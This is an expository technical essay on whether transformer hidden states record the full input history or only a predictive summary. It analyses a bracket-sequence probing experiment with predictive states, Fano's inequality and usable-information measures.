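# Linear probes as evidence that transformer hidden states keep the full history rather than a compressed summary

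## What does it mean for a hidden state to keep the full history?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and, at every position, gives a probability for each token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, one for each position in each layer. Because the predictions depend on the hidden states, researchers who want to know what information a model holds about its input usually start by examining them.

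Researchers would like to know how much of the past a hidden state retains. It could hold a record of everything that mattered in the input so far, or only enough to predict what comes next. To tell the two apart, they usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads some fact about the input off the hidden state. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) scattered a string of brackets among random tokens, and a probe identified the exact order of the brackets so far with over 95% accuracy. This suggests a record, but "keeping the history" can mean several things, and a probe's accuracy is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

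### How a transformer computes a hidden state

The prefix at position $t$ is the part of the sequence up to and including token $t$. A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token, and it also takes in a signal for where the token stands. The layers then revise these vectors one after another. At position $t$, a layer computes a "query" from the current vector, and it computes a "key" and a "value" from the vector at each position from 1 to $t$. The inner product of the query with a key sets how much weight that position gets. The layer then adds the weighted average of the values to the vector at $t$. Leaving out some rescaling, and the fact that several such operations run side by side:

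$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query. This operation is attention. A small feed-forward network then reworks the vector at $t$ without reference to any other position, which makes attention the only step that mixes positions, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out. After the last layer the model compares the vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token and turns the scores into probabilities.

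The hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Aboulalaâ gives its length in language models as between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers. Yan and colleagues trained small six-layer models on dice rolls, with hidden states of 128 numbers.

The sum runs only over positions up to $t$. This restriction, called the causal mask, keeps the model from seeing the next token, which it has to predict. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, note that the outputs up to position $t$ therefore depend only on the inputs up to position $t$. The starting vector at $t$ depends on token $t$ alone. If every vector in one layer depends only on tokens at or before its own position, then so does every vector in the next, because attention uses no vectors from later positions. *StateComp* (2026) states the same fact as a proposition: appending tokens to an input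 leaves every existing hidden state unchanged.

With fixed weights, the hidden state is a function of the whole prefix. The same prefix always gives the same vector, and every earlier token can affect that vector because the attention weights are never exactly zero.

A hidden state can depend on every token in the prefix without retaining every token. For example, the number of pages in a book depends on the whole book, but nobody could recover the plot from it. A hidden state also cannot contain information that the prefix lacks. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that, for deterministic models, the question is therefore how a model represents and organises the information already in its input, and whether it uses that information.

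### Looking back instead of carrying forward

A recurrent network has a state of fixed size and updates it token by token, $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, so that state is its only record of earlier tokens. A transformer instead stores the keys and values of every past token in a cache that grows with the text, and it attends over the whole cache at each new token. As Park and Yang (2026) point out in *When Less Memory Helps*, one can write a transformer in the recurrent form only by counting the entire cache as its state.

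The difference is large in practice. Park and Yang gave models lists of up to 1,024 random key–value pairs, then asked for a single value. At full length, a small recurrent model (RWKV-7) with a state of 16,384 numbers recalled 95% of the values when a cue before the list named the key, and 7.5% without that cue. A transformer recalled everything with or without the cue. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long strings, while a fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy.

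A transformer can always look back at earlier positions. When it repeats the first word of a long text on request, it may fetch the word at that moment from the position where it appeared, so good recall is not evidence that the vectors in between stored the word. For the same reason, the architecture doesn't require the vector at position $t$ to store information about the earlier text. If the vector does so anyway, that needs an explanation.

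The transformer architecture also puts little pressure on the model to summarize its history. Park and Yang trained a recurrent model and a transformer to recall pixels from handwritten digits, then tested them on pixels that had been withheld. The recurrent model filled in the missing pixels with a balanced accuracy of 0.86. The transformer scored 0.50, which is chance, because it predicted blank background wherever it had nothing to copy. Limited memory had led the recurrent model to learn something about the shapes of digits. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from one training run per architecture.

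### How far back the past matters

How much history a model needs depends on the data. In a first-order Markov sequence, the next token depends on the present one and on nothing earlier:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

In snakes and ladders, the square a counter stands on fixes the odds for its next square, however it got there, so its moves form a first-order Markov sequence. In a Markov sequence of order $w$, the odds for the next token depend only on the last $w$ tokens. For example, a sequence in which each letter usually copies the letter two places back has order 2. Treating the last $w$ tokens as a single large token turns any order-$w$ sequence into a first-order one, a standard trick that Aboulalaâ applies to language models. Strictly speaking, a transformer with a context window of $L$ tokens generates text of order $L$, but when $L$ is in the thousands,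 those $L$ tokens are hardly a summary.

Some sequences have no finite order. In balanced brackets, for example, every closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. The strings `()()()` and `(()()()` end in the same six characters, but a closing bracket can come next only after the longer one. Adding more pairs to both strings can make their shared ending longer than any fixed window, so no fixed number of recent characters is always enough to tell whether a closing bracket is allowed. Yan and colleagues classify their scattered brackets as non-Markovian in this sense.

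Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias also have no finite Markov order. The tosses are independent once the bias is known, but anyone who doesn't know it should use every toss so far, including the first, as evidence about it. The dice rolls of Yan and colleagues are a six-sided version of this. They are Markov only *given* the die's hidden probabilities, which a model has to infer from the sequence.

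### Summaries that lose nothing

The coin also shows that having no finite order is a long way from having to remember everything. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, a particular record with $h$ heads and $k$ tails has probability $p^h(1-p)^k$. The order of the tosses does not enter. Suppose that every bias was equally likely beforehand. Then the probability of heads on the next toss is

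$$\frac{h+1}{h+k+2}$$

which comes to two thirds after seven heads and three tails, in whatever order they fell. There are $2^{100}$ possible records of a hundred tosses and only 101 possible counts of heads. Someone who stores the count needs fewer than seven bits instead of a hundred, and predicts exactly as well.

A function of the past is a sufficient statistic if it predicts the future as well as the whole past does. No summary can predict better than that, because Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) prove in *Computational Mechanics* that knowing only a summary of the past leaves at least as much uncertainty about the future as knowing the whole past.

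The full history is itself a sufficient statistic, but others can be smaller. Shalizi and Crutchfield find the smallest by grouping together histories that give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. Each group is a predictive state, which they call a causal state. Knowing the rest of the history doesn't improve any forecast made from the predictive state.

Suppose instead that the coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time, with each bias equally likely. An ideal observer carries a belief state from toss to toss, which is the probability distribution over the hidden cause given the input so far. It starts at one half for each bias. Every head multiplies the odds in favor of the heads-heavy bias by three, and every tail divides them by three. The odds are therefore nine to one, a belief of 0.9, both after two heads and after heads, heads, tails, heads.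 Only the lead of heads over tails matters, so that lead is the predictive state. The pair of counts is still sufficient, but it contains more information than is needed for any prediction.

If the hidden cause itself changes over time, the updating works in much the same way. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the belief as a row of probabilities $\eta$. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one setting of the cause to another. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief is

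$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to one again. Many different inputs can lead to the same belief.

Predicting everything that can follow can require more information than predicting the next token. Shai and colleagues use a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Someone who joins midway and sees 01 knows that a random bit comes next and then a 0. Someone who sees 10 also faces even odds on the next token, but the one after that will be a 1 three times out of four. The two cases therefore have different predictive states even though their next-token predictions are the same. A model that dropped the difference would make worse predictions one token later. A recurrent network has to keep it, since its state must hold whatever the best prediction of the whole future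 requires. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

These definitions make the difference between a full history and a summary precise. In the example with a choice between two coins, a hidden state that carried only the predictive state would be the same after heads-heads-heads-tails as after tails-heads-heads-heads. A hidden state that kept the full history would differ between the two sequences, even though the difference doesn't affect any forecast.

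### What a probe measures

To train a probe, researchers freeze a trained model's weights, run many inputs through it and save the hidden states at a chosen layer. They label each saved vector with the property of interest, such as the number of heads so far or the result of the third toss. They train the probe on some of these pairs and test it on the rest, because a probe with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples and learn nothing general. Belinkov (2021) gives the formal version of this procedure in *Probing Classifiers*.

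A linear probe computes one score per possible label, $Wh + b$, and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the correct label gets a high probability. The boundaries between labels are flat. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds a nonlinear step and computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Its boundaries can bend, so it can find information that a linear probe misses. But it can also compute more of the answer itself, which makes its successes harder to attribute to the model.

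Accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which the probe picks the right label. It means little without a comparison: if 90% of the examples have the same label, a probe that ignores the hidden state altogether can score 90%. When the property is a number instead of a label, researchers fit a regression and report

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect read-out gives 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0.

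Shai and colleagues tested for belief states by fitting a linear map from 64-number hidden states to the true beliefs about a hidden cause with three possible values. When they fitted the map on only 20% of the data, its error on the other 80% was about as low as when they fitted it on all the data. They then shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted again, and the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle of possible beliefs. This rules out the possibility that a linear map from 64 dimensions would produce the expected picture from any data.

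### Present, readable, used

Neuroscientists and philosophers began arguing about what it means for a system to "represent" something before machine-learning researchers did. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways people use the word. An internal state may carry the information, it may carry it in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. The same distinctions apply to a hidden state that "keeps" its history.

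The history is present in a hidden state if no two of the histories being considered produce the same vector. Some decoder, possibly a very complex one, could then recover the history from the vector. This is a weak requirement, and there is a proof that transformers in general meet it.

For the history to be readable, a simple decoder must be able to recover it from a realistic amount of data, so readability always depends on the kind of probe. Imagine a hidden state with a single entry that stores the full record of coin tosses as the digits of a binary fraction, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A linear probe gets the first toss right every time by checking whether the number is at least one half. It does hardly better than chance on the tenth toss, because the tenth digit changes 1,023 times as the number goes from 0 to 1, and a single threshold can match only one of those changes. In a biological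 example from Baker and colleagues, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot recover it until the brain has processed the signal further.

The model uses the history if changing this information in the hidden state would change what the model does. In the binary fraction example, the next layer might respond only to the first digit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns of such "leftover" information, which remains from earlier processing but which no later step uses.

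High probe accuracy on held-out data is good evidence that a hidden state contains the information in readable form, for inputs like those in the test. It does not show that the model uses the information, and a model can also use information that a linear probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the model's answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe read the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but they had no influence on the answer.

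## Could a shorter summary have served for the bracket task?

In each bracket sequence, Yan and colleagues planted a balanced string of 20 brackets, keeping the brackets in order but scattering them among random background tokens. The bracket prefix is the ordered list of brackets seen so far, without the background tokens. For example, the bracket prefix of `( a b ( c )` is `(()`. This is what their probe identified from the hidden state.

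Yan and colleagues attribute their result to the bracket source, which they say "admits no compact sufficient statistic". If they are right, the model has to store the brackets themselves to predict well, which would explain the probe's success. Otherwise, the model kept much more than it needed, and the result needs another explanation.

They argue that brackets have no finite order, but neither do the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, which two counts summarise completely. Brackets of a single type look similar. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) notes that a model can handle them just by counting unclosed brackets, whereas with several types it must track a sequence. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), transformers predict which tokens may legally follow each bracket. With one bracket type, the count of open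 brackets determines this, since a closing bracket is legal when the count is above zero and the end marker is legal when it is zero.

Yan and colleagues also used one bracket type, but their model had to predict probabilities. These depend on which strings the experimenters planted, so a list of legal tokens isn't enough to determine them.

### Counting the ways to finish

Suppose all 16,796 balanced strings of length 20 are equally likely. Partway through a string, let $h$ be the number of unclosed brackets and $r$ the number of brackets still to come. The remaining brackets must bring the count of unclosed brackets to zero, so $k = (r-h)/2$ of them open and the rest close. There are $\binom{r}{k}$ ways to order them if we ignore the requirement that the count never fall below zero.

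Some of those orders are illegal because the count reaches $-1$ along the way. Flipping every bracket after the first such moment turns an illegal order into a sequence that ends at $-2$ and contains $k-1$ opening brackets. The same flip turns any sequence ending at $-2$ back into an illegal order, so there are exactly $\binom{r}{k-1}$ of them. Subtracting leaves the number of legal completions:

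$$N(h,r) = \binom{r}{k} - \binom{r}{k-1} = \frac{h+1}{r+1}\binom{r+1}{(r-h)/2}$$

The order of the earlier brackets appears nowhere in this argument. Two bracket prefixes with the same $h$ and $r$ have exactly the same completions, and each completion is equally likely because each string is. The chance that the next bracket opens is the share of completions that begin with an opening bracket:

$$\frac{N(h+1,\,r-1)}{N(h,r)} = \frac{(h+2)(r-h)}{2r(h+1)}$$

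After seven brackets, with 13 to come, the possibilities are these:

| Open-bracket count | Bracket prefixes with that count | Completions of each | Chance that the next bracket opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 429 | 69% |
| 3 | 14 | 572 | 48% |
| 5 | 6 | 429 | 36% |
| 7 | 1 | 208 | 26% |

For example, `()()()(` and `((()))(` both have a count of 1, and a perfect predictor would treat them identically from then on. (Counts 1 and 5 both leave 429 completions, but the completions themselves differ, since they have to close different numbers of brackets.)

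A predictor needs the number of brackets seen so far as well as the number still open. With one bracket open, the chance of another opening is 69% when 13 brackets remain, 50% when three remain and zero when one remains. The chance depends on how many remain because the strings have a fixed length and are all equally likely. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning* instead builds its strings step by step and, whenever any brackets are open, closes the last one with probability one half. Under that rule, the number of open brackets alone gives the odds until the string reaches its set length.

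The random tokens between the brackets don't change the conclusion, as long as none of them is a bracket. Until all 20 brackets have appeared, each new position has a 0.25 probability of holding the next bracket, whatever came before. The count and the number of brackets seen are therefore enough to predict the full token sequence, so the premise of Yan and colleagues is false for this version of the task.

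### The smallest summary

A summary must do more than predict the next bracket. The next bracket is certain to open after both `()` and `()()`, but 18 brackets remain in the first case and 16 in the second. Shalizi's *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* therefore requires that a summary predict the next symbol and also be recursive, meaning that its old value and the new symbol determine its new value. The pair of numbers meets both conditions. The formula above gives the odds from the pair, and each new bracket adds one to the number seen and moves the count up or down by one.

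No smaller summary would do. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* recounts that the physicists Crutchfield and Young, who defined predictive states, drew on Nerode equivalence, an older procedure from automata theory that groups together beginnings that allow the same endings. When all strings are equally likely, this grouping yields the predictive states, because two bracket prefixes that allow the same completions also give them the same probabilities. Prefixes with different counts never share a completion, and neither do prefixes of different lengths, since their completions differ in length too. Each possible pair of count and length is therefore its own predictive state. Strings of 20 brackets have only 66 such states across all positions, compared with 252 possible prefixes at the halfway point alone.

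*What Is a Macrostate?* takes from Shalizi and Crutchfield the result that if a grouping of histories predicts perfectly, each group falls within a single predictive state. The 35 bracket prefixes of length 7 subdivide four predictive states in this way. *Computational Mechanics* measures the memory a process requires by its statistical complexity, which is the average information in its predictive state. At the seventh bracket, this is about 1.5 bits. The prefix itself contains about 5.1 bits, so about 3.6 bits do not help predict the rest of the sequence.

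### A limited pool of strings

All this assumes that any balanced string can turn up. Yan and colleagues describe a finite training set of strings, and a small enough set changes the answer. Strings of length 6 show how. There are five of them:

| String | First three brackets | Last three brackets |
|---|---|---|
| `((()))` | `(((` | `)))` |
| `(()())` | `(()` | `())` |
| `(())()` | `(()` | `)()` |
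| `()(())` | `()(` | `())` |
| `()()()` | `()(` | `)()` |

When the pool contains all five strings, `(()` and `()(` have the same two possible endings, `())` and `)()`, with even odds. If `(())()` is removed from the pool, `(()` can only be followed by `())`, so the next bracket is certain to open, while the odds after `()(` remain even. Both prefixes have one unclosed bracket and three brackets to come, so that pair of numbers no longer predicts as well as the prefix does. A model that has learned which strings are in the pool can use the difference between the prefixes to predict the next bracket.

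The size of the training pool therefore matters. The paper refers to "K Dyck tasks", one task per string, but its account of the experiment doesn't give K. One analysis uses 64 strings, which may or may not have been the whole pool.

Yan and colleagues tested their probe on prefixes of two to seven brackets, and its labels include all 35 possible bracket prefixes of length 7. A random pool of 64 strings would contain about 29 of these prefixes on average, and would contain all 35 less than once in 500 attempts. If the labels came from the training pool, then the pool was probably larger than 64 strings, unless someone picked the strings to cover every prefix. It could have held anywhere from a few hundred strings to the full 16,796, since a random pool of 256 would contain all 35 prefixes about 93% of the time.

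If the model trained on all or nearly all the strings, four predictive states would have been enough at length 7, yet the hidden state separated 35 cases. In that case, a compact summary existed, so the architecture or training would have to explain why the hidden state separated more cases than prediction required.

If the model trained on a few dozen strings, the bracket prefix at length 7 is the predictive state, or very nearly. In a pool of 64, about two strings would begin with each bracket prefix that occurs, and two prefixes would rarely share the same completions. A model that had compressed its history perfectly would then pass the probe test as easily as one that recorded everything. Yan and colleagues would be right that no compact summary exists at that length, but the rules of balanced brackets would have little to do with it, since the same would be true of 64 random strings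 of zeros and ones.

For a pool of intermediate size, the answer is mixed. With 1,000 random strings, about 26 would begin with a typical bracket prefix of length 7 and count 1. The true chance of an opening bracket would differ from the formula's 69% by around nine percentage points in either direction, depending on which strings were in the pool. The count and the number of brackets seen would therefore not be strictly sufficient, but at this point in the string, a model that relied on them would predict only slightly worse than one that had memorized the pool. Training would only weakly favor keeping the order of the brackets.

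### Predicting the next bracket and identifying the string

Working out which string is planted takes more information than predicting what comes next. Before any brackets appear, an ideal observer's belief state gives every string in the pool the same probability. Each bracket then rules out the strings that don't match it. The remaining strings stay equally likely, since each would have produced the brackets seen so far with probability 1. After `(()` in the five-string example, the belief state gives `(()())` and `(())()` a probability of one half each.

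Two different bracket prefixes of the same length have no surviving strings in common, so they always lead to different belief states. An observer who knows how many brackets have appeared can also recover the prefix from the belief state by copying that many brackets from the start of any surviving string. For that observer, the belief state and the prefix carry exactly the same information. Decoding the prefix with a probe therefore doesn't show whether the model stores a list of past brackets or a belief about which string it is seeing.

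Either of these can be larger than prediction requires. With all five strings in the pool, `(()` and `()(` lead to beliefs about entirely different strings but the same forecasts. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes a version of predictive states for forecasting one process from another, and the same idea works if the target is the identity of the planted string. Histories are then grouped by the probabilities they give over strings, and among histories with equally many brackets, each bracket prefix forms its own group. Yan and colleagues' premise is therefore correct for identifying the string, whatever the pool, but for predicting the tokens, which is what the training rewarded, it holds only if the pool is limited.

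Yan and colleagues' own results on simpler data make the belief reading plausible. In the dice experiment, hidden states lay close to a weighted average of a few vectors, one for each die, and the weights tracked the probability of each die given the rolls so far. If the bracket model did the same with one vector per string, its hidden state after each prefix would be the average of the vectors for the strings that still fit that prefix. Different sets of strings would almost always have different averages, even with thousands of strings in 128 dimensions, so a suitable probe could tell them apart. Yan and colleagues present brackets as the case where "no compact belief state forms", and they test this with the open-bracket count as the candidate. A belief state over strings isn't compact, so their test isn't evidence against it.

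### Fairer rivals than the count

The open-bracket count is also an unfair stand-in for a summary because it doesn't include which bracket came last. Of the 14 bracket prefixes with length 7 and count 3, nine end in an opening bracket and five in a closing one. A hidden state starts out as the vector for the current token, so it would be surprising if the latest bracket left no trace in it.

The current token can leave a large trace in the hidden state. Yan and colleagues measured this trace in a model of the same size trained on Markov sequences. After they removed the hidden-state variance that the hidden task and the model's own predictions could explain, the current token accounted for 89 to 94% of the remainder in the first four layers and about 73% in the last. In the bracket model, Yan and colleagues found that 58 to 84% of the variance, depending on the layer, remained among hidden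 states with the same open-bracket count. If that model also keeps a large trace of the current token, much of this variance could remain even if its hidden states held only the count and the latest bracket. The figure is therefore weak evidence for a full record.

Better rivals are easy to construct. They could include the last three brackets, which Yan and colleagues already use as a local window in another measurement. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) suggests another candidate. Its models handle 20 bracket types, and one of the variables it studies is the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed. With a single type, the identity of that bracket is no information at all, but its place in the string could be, since a model that matches brackets in pairs has to find it. At length 7, the candidates divide the 35 bracket prefixes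 as follows:

| Summary | Groups at length 7 |
|---|---|
| Open-bracket count | 4 |
| Count and latest bracket | 7 |
| Count and place of the latest unclosed bracket | 10 |
| Count and last three brackets | 18 |
| Full bracket prefix | 35 |

A probe couldn't identify the right bracket prefix nearly every time from any of these alternatives, so they don't undermine the probe result. They do matter when Yan and colleagues compare how much of the variance in hidden states the count and the full bracket prefix explain. A grouping that subdivides a coarser one always explains at least as much variance, so the full bracket prefix had to explain at least as much as the count. The informative number is how much variance the full prefix explains beyond the count and the last three brackets combined.

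With a small training pool, the fair alternative to the full history is the set of completions that the pool still allows, and computing it requires the training strings. The pool matters less towards the end of a string. After 14 brackets, a random pool of 64 strings would typically contain about 63 different prefixes, nearly all with only one completion in the pool. The last six brackets can be arranged in only 20 ways, so those prefixes would fall into about 20 predictive states. After 18 brackets, the count of unclosed brackets is a perfect summary for every possible pool, because the string must end in `()` if the count is zero and `))` if it is two.

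Yan and colleagues report that at every length from 7 to 18, averaged over layers, the count left 52 to 79% of the variance in hidden states unexplained, while the bracket prefix left only 2 to 4% unexplained. So even at length 18, hidden states differed substantially between histories with the same future. This is better evidence of surplus memory than anything at length 7, because it holds regardless of what the model was trained on. The latest bracket could still account for part of the difference, since a string with two brackets open may end in either an opening or a closing bracket.

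Testing strings whose first 18 brackets leave none open would remove that doubt, because they all end in a closing bracket at that point. About 19 of 64 random strings would qualify. These strings have the same number of open brackets, the same latest bracket and the same distribution of future brackets. If their hidden states still differed according to the earlier brackets, prediction could not explain the difference.

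## How much does a given probe accuracy prove?

Yan and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from the final layer. It reduces the 128 numbers in a hidden state to two and passes them to a small MLP, which picks one of the possible bracket prefixes. Each prefix length from 2 to 7 has its own MLP. Validation accuracy was above 95% at every length and reached 98.6% at length 7. They describe the hidden state as an "essentially lossless record" of the prefix.

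A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers the probe had to choose from. Converting the accuracy into bits accounts for that number and allows a comparison with the shorter summaries that could have been enough for the task.

### From accuracy to bits

Let $X$ be the bracket prefix, $\hat X$ the probe's guess and $h$ the hidden state. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to name the prefix, and $H(X \mid \hat X)$ is the average number still needed by someone who has seen the guess. Suppose the probe is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time and that there are $M$ possible prefixes. Someone with the guess first needs to learn whether it is right, which takes at most

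$$H_2(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits on average. If it is right, nothing more is needed. If it is wrong, picking the true prefix from the other $M-1$ takes at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits. Therefore

$$H(X \mid \hat X) \le H_2(e) + e\log_2(M-1)$$

This is Fano's inequality, and *Quantum information theory* proves it in much the same way, by introducing a variable that records whether the guess was wrong. The probe computes its guess from the hidden state alone, so the guess cannot contain more information about the prefix than the hidden state does. As *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) spells out, the same bound then applies to $H(X \mid h)$. The mutual information between prefix and hidden state, $I(X;h) = H(X) - H(X \mid h)$, is thus at least

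$$H(X) - H_2(e) - e\log_2(M-1)$$

Researchers more often use Fano's inequality to prove that no method can succeed when the data contain too little information. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains this use. Here we know the probe's error rate and use the inequality to bound the information in the hidden states.

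Yan and colleagues don't make this calculation for their probe. The version below assumes that all 16,796 balanced strings are equally likely in the test data.

At length 7, each of the 20 prefixes with an open-bracket count of 1 or 5 begins 429 strings, so each has a probability of 2.55%. Each of the 14 prefixes with count 3 begins 572 strings (3.41%), and the single prefix with count 7 begins 208 (1.24%). The entropy of the prefix is

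$$20(0.0255)\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.0255} + 14(0.0341)\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.0341} + 0.0124\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.0124} \approx 5.11 \text{ bits}$$

The four counts have probabilities of 35.8%, 47.7%, 15.3% and 1.2%, which gives an entropy of 1.53 bits. Someone who knows only the count can do no better than name one of the likeliest prefixes with that count, and will be right in

$$\frac{429 + 572 + 429 + 208}{16{,}796} \approx 9.8\%$$

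of cases. The probe's error rate was 0.014. With 35 prefixes, the two terms in Fano's inequality are $H_2(0.014) \approx 0.106$ and $0.014 \times \log_2 34 \approx 0.071$, so at most 0.18 bits are missing. The hidden state therefore contains at least 4.93 of the 5.11 bits.

The count accounts for at most 1.53 bits, so at least 3.40 of the 3.57 bits that the count leaves open must concern the arrangement of the brackets. Richer summaries also fall well short of the probe's accuracy. The count and the latest bracket together would allow 18% accuracy, and the count and the last three brackets would allow 51%.

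These figures depend little on the assumption about the strings. If the 35 prefixes were equally frequent in the test data, the bound would be 4.95 bits and the best accuracy achievable from the count would be 11%.

The number of alternatives matters much more. At length 2, the only prefixes are `((` and `()`, with an entropy of 0.87 bits, and 95% accuracy guarantees just 0.58 bits. At length 7, the same accuracy guarantees 4.57 bits. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) gives a similar example, in which 99% accuracy on a two-way choice corresponds to only 0.92 bits. In *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, Zheng and Benjamini (2016) object to accuracy as a measure in brain imaging because experimenters can raise it by sorting their stimuli into fewer classes.

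### What 98.6% leaves open

A lossless record would allow an error rate of zero. The probe was wrong about once in 70 cases, and the distribution of those errors matters. Suppose the model gave `(((((((` and `(((((()` the same hidden state. The best possible probe would answer `(((((()` for both and be wrong only on the 208 strings that begin with seven opening brackets, for an accuracy of 98.8%. The reported accuracy is slightly lower than this, so it is compatible with the model having completely lost one distinction.

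The accuracy is also compatible with no loss of information, because the errors could come from the probe, which has to work from two numbers. A table of how often the probe mistook each prefix for each of the others would help to distinguish lost information from probe error. Zheng and Benjamini note that such a table also yields its own lower bound on the information, which brain-imaging researchers already use widely.

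The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, which stopped at length 7, where there are 35 possible prefixes. There are 252 at length 10 and 16,796 at length 18, by which point the prefix determines the whole string. If every string is in the pool, identifying one at length 18 takes 14.0 bits, nearly three times as many as at length 7. High accuracy at length 7 is therefore only weak evidence that the hidden state keeps the full prefix at length 18.

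Yan and colleagues measured variance up to length 18, where the prefix still explains nearly all the variance in the hidden states. This figure is an average over many prefixes. It shows that hidden states with the same prefix lie close together compared with the overall spread, but a few pairs of prefixes could share a hidden state without noticeably changing the average.

### Information that was there anyway

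There is a more basic objection to the 4.93 bits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that a language model $f$ never gives two different inputs the same vectors. Some function $f^{-1}$ then recovers the input $S$ from the vectors. Since processing can only lose information about a property $T$,

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;f(S)) \ge I(T;f^{-1}(f(S))) = I(T;S)$$

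The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the property as the input does, however well or badly the model handles it. If the assumption holds for the bracket model, we knew before the experiment that its hidden state contains all 5.11 bits, and the probe established slightly less than that.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to estimate information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. They also recommend comparing the result with a control function $c$, which deliberately discards part of the vector $R$:

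$$\text{gain} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

In their experiments, $c$ kept only the identity of the word. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from the vectors of BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and from fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages. In English, BERT added 0.16 bits to what fastText provided, out of an entropy of 3.61 bits. For grammatical relations between words, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, but by at most about 12% of the entropy.

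To address this objection, *Before the Choice* defines what it studies partly by comparison with baselines that reconstruct a property from the input. An experiment in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows why such baselines are needed. In the easiest condition, a linear probe recovered the ideal observer's belief state from the hidden states of small transformers with an $R^2$ of 0.925. A probe that saw only the last four tokens came slightly closer to the true beliefs, so the high $R^2$ alone is not strong evidence that the transformers learned a belief state.

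A four-token window could not explain the bracket result. On average, seven planted brackets take 28 tokens to appear, and a four-token window ending in a planted bracket contains fewer than two. An untrained transformer is the more relevant baseline because it also has access to the whole prefix.

### Usable information

If the information is always there, the useful measure is how much of it a limited decoder can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an intercepted coded message in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The message contains full information about the enemy's plans in the ordinary sense, but a reader who can't decrypt it can't use that information.

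Their definition starts by fixing a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor $f$ turns a vector $r$ into probabilities for the label $y$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right]$$

The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction that ignores the vector:

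$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R)$$

With no restriction on the predictors, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If they are linear predictors of a number with a fixed amount of noise, it amounts to $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of that number. The hidden state that stores coin tosses as the digits of a binary fraction contains one full bit about the tenth toss, but a linear probe can use almost none of it. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can grow through computation, as it does when someone decrypts an encrypted message. A later layer of a transformer can therefore contain more usable information about the prefix than an earlier one.

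The bracket result still holds despite the objection of Pimentel and colleagues if it is restated as a claim about usable information. We can turn each of the probe's guesses into a set of probabilities, with 98.6% on the guessed prefix and the remaining 1.4% spread evenly over the other 34. The average loss of these predictions is exactly $H_2(e) + e\log_2 34$, or 0.18 bits. At least 4.93 bits are therefore usable by a family of probes that includes the bracket probe with this extra step. This claim is more interesting than the one about mutual information because no theorem guarantees it in advance.

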